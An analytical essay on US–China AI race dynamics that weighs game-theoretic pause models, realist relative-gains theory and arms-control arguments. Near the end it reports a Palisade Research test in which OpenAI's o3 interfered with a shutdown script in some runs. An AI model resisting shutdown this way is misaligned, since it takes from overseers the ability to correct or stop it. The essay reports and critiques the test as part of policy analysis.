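In Roussel and colleagues' game model, whether a country should pause depends heavily on whether its rival does. Two countries each choose to race or to pause, and a winner who raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. For two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, a country whose rival is pausing prefers to pause if the harm from losing control is more than about 1.6 times the benefit of winning safely. If the rival is racing, the threshold is about 8.9 times. A government that puts the figure at 4 should therefore keep a pause that China keeps, but refuse to pause alone. If it signs an agreement and China secretly cheats, it ends up pausing alone.

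Alexander's readers raised this possibility, and the best of their comments at Astral Codex Ten are much stronger than his Opponent's arguments. One reader imagined China starting to cheat after two, four or ten years. America might catch it quickly and go back to full speed, but its lead would have shrunk from ten years to two because China had spent the pause building chip factories. This objection is partly about cheating and partly about the treaty's scope, because building factories would not violate a pause that covered only training. The lead could therefore shrink even if China kept every promise. Another reader concluded that a pause would have to cover chip production and research as well, which would make it a much larger treaty. Someone else replied that America could keep building factories too.

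Another commenter feared that both governments would rather be able to cheat than catch the other cheating, and so would deliberately negotiate weak monitoring. Each would then race in secret, assuming the other was doing the same, while safety researchers outside government would have only old public models to study. Both countries would be racing under a nominal pause, so this scenario doesn't support the Opponent's complaint that only America would stop.

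To defend the Opponent, a hawk needs an argument like this:

1. Under a mutual pause, America holds back for as long as it believes that China is holding back.
2. China would secretly continue.
3. America would not find out and respond in time to protect itself.
4. If only America is really holding back, it is as badly off as if it had paused alone.
5. So a mutual pause would leave America as badly off as a unilateral one.

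The first premise is simply the definition of conditional restraint. The second is a reasonable fear, but cheating alone does limited damage. If America found out within a month and resumed training, it would have lost about a month, and the two countries would be racing again. The argument therefore depends on the third premise.

That premise could be true for three reasons. America might miss the violation, as Durns expects. It might see the violation and do nothing, because the officials who negotiated the treaty did not want to admit it had failed. Or it might respond promptly but too late, which is what the reader worried about chip factories had in mind. Better inspectors would help with the first problem, but not much with the second.

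The fourth premise is too strong. If America paused alone, China could openly use every data centre it has, but under a treaty it could cheat only with the computing power it could hide, and a larger project would be easier to find. One of Alexander's readers suggested that China could train AI on its citizens' phones by reserving 2 per cent of their batteries through an update to WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Others doubted it, because phone chips are poorly suited to training and coordinating so many devices would be very hard. A country that cheats may well find computing power that it can hide but can't use for frontier training.

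The argument works against an agreement with no effective checks. If the agreement includes inspections, a hawk has to show that they would fail or that nobody would act on what they found. Beall takes the third premise seriously but doesn't assume it must be true, and would consider a verified deal on superintelligence.

### When advocates call a one-sided step mutual

Another of Alexander's readers had good reason to doubt that advocates of a mutual pause mean what they say. If China refuses, they must either keep building or "pause anyway", and someone who publishes a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sounds likely to pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, people who put the cost of losing control above 8.9 would pause even if China refused. However, Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, explicitly rejects a one-sided pause in it.

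Some proposals really are one-sided. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, calls it a version of a pause, and Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, argue that pausing data centres means pausing AI. Congress cannot stop construction in China, so a critic could answer Alexander's challenge by naming Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. Sanders held a forum on cooperation a month later, but that does not make the bill mutual.

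Krueger's plan is less clear. He says none of its steps has the United States pausing unilaterally, but that depends on what company leaders would require before pausing in the first step. If they would pause only once Chinese companies did too, he is right. If they would pause as soon as their American competitors agreed, the United States would slow down alone until the two governments reached a deal, which might never happen.

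Amodei is more open that his plan has companies in democracies slow down before China has agreed to anything. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The delay applies to only one American company and requires nothing of China. Amodei also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

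Other calls for pacing are harder to classify as one-sided or mutual. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Such tools could serve either kind of restraint. By contrast, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank Center for American Progress, urged both governments to take up pacing at their September talks, so its proposal was bilateral.

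Chinese critics see Amodei's plan as one-sided against China. The state-backed Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for curbing China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Two days later, Leavy called the same plan a gift to China. The plan included both limits on American laboratories and chip restrictions on China, so each side had something to object to.

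A one-sided first step can still be sensible. A six-week delay would use up a small part of a nine-month lead, if America has one that long, and might persuade Beijing that American companies are serious. But to make the step conditional, its supporters must say in advance what they will do if China doesn't follow. For example, they could set a date for American companies to return to full speed unless China has accepted matching limits.

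## Realist theory and the problem of relative gains

Even if China would keep a restraint agreement and let inspectors confirm that it had, America might still have a reason to refuse the deal if China gained more from it than America did. Realist scholars of international relations have long argued that rival states reject deals for this reason, even when both would be better off. They distinguish absolute gains, which are what a state itself gains, from relative gains, which are what it gains compared with its rival. Their theory supports the charge that a deal would be self-defeating even if both sides kept it.

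### Why states count each other's gains

Realists start from anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. A firm whose partner breaks a contract can go to court, but a government whose treaty partner cheats has to look after itself. Kenneth Waltz called this a self-help system in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), a founding text of modern realism. He assumed only that states want to survive. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer 1994) contrasts this with the view of his older rival, Hans Morgenthau, that states have an innate will to power. On Waltz's view, two governments with purely defensive aims can still end up competing.

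Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, used this premise to criticize liberal institutionalists, scholars who had argued from the prisoner's dilemma that fear of cheating is the main obstacle to cooperation. They believed that institutions, meaning agreed rules and the bodies that monitor them, could reduce that fear by exposing cheats early and making them lose future deals. Grieco replied that anarchy makes states reluctant to cooperate even when they share interests. Each player in a standard prisoner's dilemma cares only about its own score, whereas a state must also consider whether its partner will eventually turn a larger gain into military strength. Robert Keohane, the leading institutionalist, later conceded that he had made a major mistake by paying too little attention to how gains are divided.

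A hypothetical example shows how this could prevent an AI deal. Suppose a mutual race is worth 3 points to America, which leads, and 1 to China, while a cap on capability is worth 4 to America and 3 to China. Both gain from the cap, but China gains 2 points and America only 1, so America's advantage shrinks from 2 points to 1. If America counts each point China gains as a loss of more than half a point for itself, it will refuse. It would accept a cap worth 4 to America and 2 to China, which preserves the gap, unless it counted each point China gained as a full point lost.

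Mearsheimer built the same concern into a harsher theory, offensive realism. He assumes that states live in anarchy, can hurt one another, cannot be sure what the others intend, want above all to survive, and think strategically about how to do so. He concludes that states therefore fear one another, rely on themselves and try to gain as much relative power as they can. Ideally a state would become the hegemon, the one power that nobody can threaten. Waltz and Grieco are defensive realists, who think states mainly want to preserve the existing balance. A defensive realist in Washington could welcome a deal that froze America's lead in AI, while an offensive realist would want the lead to grow, as Trump does when he calls for unchallenged dominance.

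Mearsheimer also argues that relative gains would still matter if neither side could cheat, because a state can turn gains made by keeping an agreement into military advantage just as well as gains made by cheating. His argument applies to AI verification, whose supporters might say that states need not fear each other if neither can cheat. He adds that cheating is a graver threat in military affairs than in trade, because a betrayed state may not survive to retaliate. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating until the other side cheats and then cheating back, works only if the betrayed state survives to another round.

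There is good evidence that governments weigh relative gains, but much of it concerns trade between allies. Mearsheimer cites Stephen Krasner's study of international communications, in which states worried little about cheating and a great deal about who gained more. Grieco found much the same in American and European talks on trade barriers, and Michael Mastanduno found it in American policy towards Japan on a fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. None of these partners was likely to attack America. Mearsheimer agrees that fear for survival cannot explain the American–European case, and suggests that governments may want their own firms to get ahead. These cases are a reason to expect hard bargaining over AI markets, but they are weaker evidence that fear of conquest would make a safety agreement impossible.

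Mearsheimer accepts that rivals sometimes cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed several arms control agreements during the Cold War. He says such deals are possible if they roughly match the distribution of power and allay fears of cheating. An AI deal that slowed both countries while preserving the American lead would meet the condition about power, but Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject it. There may be terms between a frozen American lead and full parity that both countries would accept, but realism alone is not enough to identify them.

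Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, thinks the realists and their critics both misdescribe such bargains. He argues that anything worth fighting over can be divided, and that a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other. When India and China reaffirmed the existing line on their disputed border in 1993, India got less than it wanted. Miller treats any goodwill that followed as a dividend, separate from the division itself. In an AI deal, the two countries would be dividing the computing power each may keep, and a lower risk of disaster would be the dividend. India still signed the 1993 agreement, so a relative loss does not always prevent a deal.

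### Gray's case that arms control must fail

The strategist Colin Gray applied realist pessimism to arms control in *House of Cards* (1992). He argued that the more two countries want to fight, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. Bauer summarizes this paradox as arms control being impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. Gray thought that political hostility drives arms competition, so a treaty that leaves the hostility in place will not hold.

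Gray's admirers have continued to make the argument. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, calls it naive to expect agreements to relieve tension between adversaries. Durns had described a reluctance to admit a treaty's failure. In August 2026 Trachtenberg's institute, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), attributed that reluctance to officials who believe that talks improve relations and therefore want to protect the talks.

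Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the same institute, apply this reasoning most directly to AI. Their claim that a treaty would leave the conflict between America and China unresolved is Gray's argument. They think AI is even less suited to arms control than the weapons he had in mind because it is a general-purpose technology. A government has more to lose by limiting a technology that serves both its economy and its armed forces, and it can less easily dismiss a rival's relative gain in that technology as merely commercial.

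Gray's paradox is strongest when the same hostility makes a treaty necessary and prevents it, as when two states preparing to fight need limits on their missiles but will not accept them. But AI can create a need for restraint that does not come from hostility. A system that escaped its developer's control could harm both countries even if neither wanted to attack, and both governments could fear such an accident without trusting each other or wishing each other well.

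According to *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, efforts at arms restraint helped create or reinforce better political relations during the Cold War. If so, waiting for relations to improve before negotiating gets the order partly wrong. The effect is hard to prove, since relations may have improved for other reasons and made the treaties possible. Gray's supporters, however, have to explain why hostile superpowers signed any treaties. They can say that the treaties constrained little that either side wanted to build, but the paradox then becomes a claim about which limits rivals will accept rather than a claim that arms control must fail.

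### How much concern for relative gains breaks a deal

In a simple model of relative gains, a state values each outcome at its own payoff minus *r* times its rival's. If *r* is 0, the state ignores its rival's payoff, and if *r* is 1, each point the rival gains hurts the state as much as a point of its own helps.

The *r* = 0 column below shows the scores from the earlier stag hunt. A state now gets 4 − 4*r* under mutual restraint. If it races alone, it gets 3 − *r*, because its rival scores only 1. Restraint is therefore stable as long as 4 − 4*r* ≥ 3 − *r*, or *r* ≤ 1/3.

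| Outcome | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint | 4 | 3.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing alone | 3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Mutual race | 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Restraining alone | 1 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −2 |

At *r* = 0.5 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, although neither side has changed its view of what AI is worth to itself. At *r* = 1 the game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is always the other's loss. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then worth the same to each side, and neither can gain by negotiating a move from one to the other.

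Concern for relative gains makes restraint harder well before it reaches *r* = 1/3. In the original game, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 75 per cent at *r* = 0.2 and to 100 per cent at *r* = 1/3. A government that cares only mildly about its relative position may therefore refuse a deal it prefers, because it cannot be confident enough that the other side will hold back.

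But in this game, concern for relative gains never makes a state prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, because each outcome gives the two sides equal payoffs. Deadlock, in which a state does prefer the race, requires a deal that gives its rival more, like the cap in the earlier example that halved America's advantage.

### Two players and the cost of using force

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal examined how far the realist conclusion depends on the number of states and the game they start from. He showed that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less among many. If two countries out of ten make a deal, one may do slightly better than the other, but both gain relative to the other eight. A country that falls behind one partner can also find allies against it.

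This supports the hawkish argument, since only America and China are close enough to the AI frontier to make a deal worthwhile. Restraint may in one respect be harder to achieve than the cooperation Snidal considered, because partners in a trade deal both gain on outsiders, while partners who slow their AI development may both lose ground to any outsider capable of continuing.

Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the starting game is not a prisoner's dilemma. The example above supports this only in part. In the stag hunt, restraint holds without any threat of retaliation as long as *r* is no more than 1/3. In the prisoner's dilemma scored 4, 3, 2 and 1, restraint needs that threat even when *r* is zero. If each side would answer a breach by racing for ever, the two can then sustain restraint when each values the next round at least half as much as the present one. At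 *r* = 0.5, each must value it at least 80 per cent as much. But restraint in the stag hunt no longer holds on its own once *r* passes 1/3, so the result depends on how much each government cares about relative gains as well as on the starting game.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated these models. Grieco objected that Snidal avoided the realist problem by assuming that partners share gains in proportion to their size, which removes most of the conflict over who gets more. This objection has less force between two countries, where Snidal and Grieco agree that relative gains matter.

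Robert Powell asked where *r* comes from. Earlier writers had assumed either that states care about relative gains or that they do not. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) instead keeps the states' preferences fixed and changes their circumstances. When a state can use force with little loss to itself, the one that gains more may attack the one that falls behind, so a state has to care about the gap even if it wants only its own prosperity. When using force would bring heavy losses, the state that gains more cannot easily use its advantage to conquer the other, and the two can cooperate. Miller concludes that concern for relative gains should be explained rather than assumed.

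For AI, Powell's argument depends on what a lead would allow a country to do. If advanced AI could find and disable an enemy's nuclear forces, the leading country could use force with less risk to itself, and any government behind in the race would have good reason to fear the gap. A lead would matter less for survival if each country could still destroy the other after losing the AI race, though it would still matter for trade and prestige and perhaps for smaller wars.

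Mearsheimer doubts that Powell's peaceful conditions occur often. Nuclear weapons made conquest ruinous during the Cold War, but the superpowers kept competing hard and watching each other's gains. He also points out that Powell gives no historical examples, and that offensive and defensive weapons are difficult to tell apart. Still, the superpowers signed arms control agreements, so the danger of using force seems to have left room for some cooperation without ending the rivalry. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) Mearsheimer maintains his view of competition, and he thinks a major crisis between America and China is likely within fifty years, according to India's World. That forecast gives both governments a reason to keep military advantages and also to want incident hotlines.

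### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, described more fully the dilemma that Arbel and Tokson see in the AI race, in which one state's defensive measures threaten another. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while a superior British fleet posed no such risk to Germany. He was right about invasion, but the British often overlooked that their navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. American officials who call their AI lead defensive may be making the same mistake, since a model that finds flaws in American software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in Chinese software.

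Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, here by being the only one to hold back, drives the security dilemma more than anything else. He contrasted Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which as an island could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, with Austria, which had strong neighbours on its borders and could not. A country that can survive being cheated for a while can wait to see what its rival does, so it can trust that rival far more easily. For an AI agreement, this favours limits loose enough for America to recover quickly from a breach, even if stricter ones would be safer while both sides complied.

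The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was also about the margin of safety. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. Both positions were compatible with Jervis's theory. He thinks ideology tends to narrow the margin, because citizens lose more by falling under a government whose values they reject. This is the best realist argument for the hawks' emphasis on China's political system. It implies that the United States would lose more if it restrained itself and China did not, whether or not an authoritarian government is more likely to break its word.

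Jervis also found an early case of a planner who overlooked mutual restraint. In a 1903 British army memo, W. G. Nicholson compared three possibilities for a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. He reasoned that Britain would be no worse off if both built, and much worse off if only Russia did, so it should build. He never considered the possibility that neither would build. If he had, Britain might still have built out of fear, but he would at least have had to explain why an agreement with Russia was impossible.

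Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. AI may meet neither condition. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a model is meant for attack or defence, and nobody yet knows which of the two advanced AI will favour. If it favours attack, the two countries are in the worst of the four combinations of these conditions, where even a peaceful state has reason to move early.

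Charles Glaser, himself a realist, drew a more hopeful conclusion in *Realists as Optimists* (1994–95). He argued that self-help does not always mean competing. A state that joins an arms race may lose it, and by making its rival less secure it may also make the rival more dangerous. Restraint can then serve the state's own interests better. Accepting real limits can also show that a state is not bent on conquest, because the same limits would hinder a greedy state more. Glaser also thought relative gains are less of an obstacle to security agreements than to other bargains. One state can benefit when the other becomes safer, since a safer rival has less reason to strike. In the terms of the worked example, *r* should be small, or even negative, when the gain is in security rather than power.

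Miller objects that Glaser never explains how cooperation through self-help would work as an institution. An AI agreement would have to specify what each side may build, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach, and Glaser's theory doesn't settle these questions. But it does show that states don't have to race just because they look after themselves. Whether racing serves the United States depends on how likely the United States is to win, how China would react to losing, and what the race itself would do to both countries.

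### A disaster that ruins both

A state that cared only about relative gains (*r* = 1) would behave absurdly when facing a shared catastrophe. It would value an outcome in which each side lost a million points at zero, the same as mutual restraint. It would race alone even if racing had a 99 per cent chance of destroying both countries, because it would come out ahead in the remaining 1 per cent of cases.

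Mearsheimer treats survival as a state's basic aim and relative power as a means to it, because a stronger state is harder to conquer. When pursuing power threatens survival, his premises count against pursuing it. No realist holds that a state should seek power at the expense of its survival. Realists usually don't need to distinguish the two aims, because a state's army threatens its rival and not itself.

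If loss of control over AI would be a shared disaster, even a small risk of it can make a deal worthwhile again after concern about relative gains had ruled it out. At *r* = 0.5, mutual restraint is worth 2 and racing alone 2.5. If racing by either side carries some chance of a disaster costing each country 20 points, and each counts half of its rival's loss as a gain, that outcome is worth −10 to each. Once the chance exceeds 4 per cent, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt again. At 10 per cent, each side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 64 per cent likely to do so. The figures are invented, and a smaller disaster would need a higher chance, but they show that a government can resent its rival's gains and still have good reason to sign.

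The danger of an AI disaster does not by itself make restraint safe. If China races regardless, American restraint would leave the risk of Chinese accidents in place and lose ground to China, so America would still do better to race. Mutual restraint requires both governments to believe in the danger, and each to believe that the other does. A president who calls it a hoax, or Chinese leaders who regard it as an American trick, would act as though the chance of disaster were zero. Realists could, however, support giving a rival some kinds of help that they would normally oppose. If a Chinese accident would ruin America too, America gains when Chinese engineers learn to control their AI systems, so long as the same knowledge does not make those systems much more powerful.

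Dodge and Hochberg come close to this argument but don't follow it through. They report a May 2025 test in which Palisade Research told several models to let themselves be shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, and in 79 of 100 when the researchers left out that instruction. Dodge and Hochberg conclude from such results that AI is beginning to act to protect itself. They then recommend that America move as fast as possible to keep its military edge, which assumes that a system that resisted its owner would still serve as the owner's weapon. The test was contrived and does not show that a future model would escape control. But if they take it as seriously as they say, as realists they should count uncontrolled AI, alongside China, as a threat to American survival.

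If AI stays under its builder's control, or if an accident would mostly harm the country that caused it, the realist case against a deal returns at nearly full strength. There are two main players, neither can easily tell the other's defensive work from preparation for attack, and a large enough lead might let one use force with little harm to itself. Under those conditions, America should refuse any limit that let China close the gap, even if China complied fully. It could still accept a hotline, or a slowdown that left the gap intact, though China would then have its own realist reasons to reject the deal.

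## Game models of when racing pays

Whether a race would serve the United States depends on its chance of winning, what it would win, and how dangerous the race would be. Game theorists have modeled these quantities and asked which values make racing a country's best choice.

Most of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, so more safety slows it down. The team with the highest score builds first, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success somewhere in between, depending on how hostile the teams are.

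Suppose two teams are racing, skill and safety vary over equally wide ranges, and neither team knows how skilled either of them is. If each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, both choose a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If two teams each value the other's success half as much as their own, both choose full safety. When the two hostile teams can see each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, because a leader that sees a rival close behind lowers its safety level to stay ahead. Inspections could therefore add to the danger, since inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping a deal may also learn how close it is to catching up.

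Two assumptions in this model are that the teams cannot agree to stop and that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. A critic who thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction could accept the second assumption, but few supporters of a pause would.

### A model in which countries can pause

Roussel and colleagues dropped both restrictions, so their two countries can pause and a disaster can be far worse than a defeat. Four quantities describe the contest. The capability gap is how far one country is ahead. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser benefits from superintelligence as much as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win, so at 2 a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Technological uncertainty determines how often the less capable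 country wins. Winning by racing carries the 15 per cent risk of losing control mentioned earlier, while pausing is safe but slower.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two equal countries with little uncertainty, a safe win is worth 1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent, but a win is then worth 0.85 minus 0.15 times the harm from a disaster. Pausing and breaking the pause are equally good when that harm is about 1.6, which is the threshold given earlier.

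The thresholds move as one country pulls ahead. Applying Roussel and colleagues' formulas to the same kind of contest gives these results:

| Leader's chance of winning if both behave alike | Leader pauses even if the follower races, at a cost above | Follower keeps a mutual pause, at a cost above | Stable outcome at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.9 | 1.6 | Both pause or both race |
| 73% | 4.3 | 2.8 | Both race |
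| 88% | 1.4 | 3.6 | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 98% | 0 | 4.1 | Leader pauses, follower races |

Roussel and colleagues call the possible results four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome, as it would be in the 73 per cent row if the cost were 5. In Trust, the game is the stag hunt. The other two worlds support the hawkish position.

In Preemption, the world where rivals are close together and do not fear disaster enough to hold back, both countries race. A modest lead can make a pause harder to keep than no lead at all. At a cost of 2, equal rivals could keep a pause, but a follower with a 27 per cent chance of winning would break it, and the leader would then race as well.

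In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. A follower with a 12 per cent chance of winning can raise it to 38 per cent by racing while the leader is paused, which is worth the danger if disaster counts as a loss of 2. The leader still does better to stay paused, because it keeps a 62 per cent chance of winning and avoids adding to the risk. This resembles the outcome Trump warns about, except that here the leader accepts it knowingly. Signing a treaty would not help unless it changed the follower's payoffs. Even a country with almost no chance of winning keeps to a mutual pause only if it puts the loss from disaster above about 4. So if China is behind, the deal depends mainly on how much Beijing fears losing control, and less on Washington's fears.

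Roussel and colleagues argue that such fears are growing, and that a stable pause may be closer than people assume. Their evidence is mostly Western and mostly from 2023 and 2024: open letters, polls of Americans, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the safety institutes that followed Britain's summit at Bletchley Park. None of it measures how Chinese leaders weigh a disaster against a victory, and Trump's talk of a hoax is evidence against growing fear in America.

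A smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the benefits, equal rivals will keep a mutual pause at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the technological uncertainty has about the same effect, because a country that may fail anyway gains less by racing.

The 15 per cent figure is harder to defend. Roussel and colleagues chose it after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Those surveys concern the danger of advanced AI in general, but the figure in the model is meant to be the extra danger from racing instead of pausing. The model also treats a pause as perfectly safe, which is more than Amodei expects from a year or two of study. If racing gave the same boost in speed at a 5 per cent risk, equal rivals would keep a mutual pause only at a cost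 above about 6.8.

### What a deal does to the leader's advantage

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause gives each country the same odds of winning as a mutual race, without the danger. Both countries therefore always prefer the pause. This rules out deadlock by assumption, so the model cannot be used to test the view that America should refuse even a deal that China would keep.

The same is true of a RAND model. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster, riskier one. The first to succeed gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and if either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss *c*. A country that keeps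 to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than one half. Accelerating is each country's best choice, whatever the other does, if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 24 and a stag hunt when *c* is above 24.

Abraham and colleagues then extend the game to many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. A country that breaks the bargain can now suffer for it in later rounds, and cooperation is easier while AGI looks distant. Cooperation is also easier if careful development earns more than accelerated development before AGI arrives, which is doubtful for companies that win customers by releasing better models sooner. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also finds that accumulating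 risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

Deadlock appears once a deal means that nobody builds superintelligence at all, because the leader gives up a contest it expected to win. A philosophy teacher's forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses this kind of model. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1, disaster −9 and a mutual pause 0. Building alone is worth more than pausing if the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent. If America would win a mutual race 80 per cent of the time, it prefers that race to a mutual pause when the chance of disaster is below about 6 per cent, so it is in deadlock. Between 6 and 10 per cent it faces a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 per cent a stag hunt. China, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race at any level of risk, so it could welcome a treaty from which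 America has nothing to gain.

The post was partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work for AGI as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without using it, but on the pessimists' own view, building AGI is the same act as using it. If a rival builds AGI in secret and controls it, he said, there is no way to retaliate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him as concluding that the case for restraint fails mathematically unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

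That threshold is correct only if a disaster is no worse than a victory is good. If a disaster is 9 times as bad as a victory is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. The calculation compares building alone with a mutual pause. America does not lose to China in either case, so how bad losing would be does not affect the threshold. Ash's fear instead affects how certain America must be that China is holding back too.

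### Whether two races are riskier than one

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Conitzer, a game theorist, asks when a country should start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Starting is worth 1 to the country that does it and nothing to its rival. It also causes an expected amount of damage to both countries, which he calls *r* (a different quantity from the *r* used earlier for relative gains). If both start, the damage might double, or it might not. Each country's payoffs are then:

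| Who starts | Damage adds up, *r* = 1/4 | Damage adds up, *r* = 3/4 | Damage adds up, *r* = 3/2 | Damage does not add up, *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| This country only | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| The rival only | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When damage adds up, starting changes a country's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever its rival does. If *r* is below 1/2, both countries start and both end up better off than if neither had, which is called deadlock. If *r* is between 1/2 and 1, both still start but end up worse off than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If *r* is above 1, a country hurts itself by starting and should hold back even if its rival does not.

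One project might carry as much risk as two if self-improving AI is either always uncontrollable or never so, whoever builds it. In that case, the game is a stag hunt at *r* = 3/2. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a duplex who both like candles and suspect that the building is extremely flammable. One candle would burn down the whole house, so if one neighbour has lit a candle, the other has nothing to lose by lighting another. He thinks it would be crazy for both to light candles, and that it would most likely happen out of habit, because they have always used tiny candles and today the shop has only large ones.

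If the damage doesn't add up and China is going to start anyway, American restraint makes nobody safer, which supports the hawk's case. But if the damage doesn't add up, an agreement also only has to stop both countries from making the first move. As Conitzer says, the truth probably lies between the two versions. Some dangers, such as a flaw in a training method that everyone uses, would be common to both projects, while others would depend on how careful each laboratory was.

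His second version never produces a prisoner's dilemma, but only because he left out rivalry. He says his argument holds whether the value of a rival's success is positive or negative. That value does not affect whether a country should start, but it does affect whether both would regret starting. Suppose that each country's success lowers the other's payoff by half a point. At *r* = 3/4, if the damage is the same whether one or both start, a country gets 1/4 from starting alone and each gets −1/4 if both start, which is a prisoner's dilemma again.

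### The argument that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of the case for racing, which are that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. They argue that these premises make a race too dangerous to enter. If an American project were about to cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres or chip plants first, perhaps with a limited conventional or cyber strike. America could avoid this only if China did not understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win. If China did not understand the stakes, America would have no reason to race. Secrecy is unlikely, since spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. If China expected to win, the race would be close, and America would have no lead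 that it could use to make its systems safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

Their second danger is loss of control. A superintelligence would be decisive only if it improved too quickly for other countries to respond, and that speed would also leave its builders little time to learn how to control it. The third danger is that the winner might lose the democracy it was racing to protect, because whoever controlled a system that could overwhelm China's armed forces could also use it to overwhelm Congress and the courts.

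This is a strong reply to advocates of a crash programme to build superintelligence. It is weaker against the White House, which mostly wants a broad technological lead, as Katzke and Futerman observe of American policy in general. Like Dodge and Hochberg, they think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are hopeful only about arms control for projects aimed at superintelligence, which they expect to be easier to distinguish from ordinary AI.

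One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples supports racing. Suppose America sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If America regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it should build. Katzke and Futerman avoid this conclusion by pointing out that America can also negotiate. But a treaty would change the answer only if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

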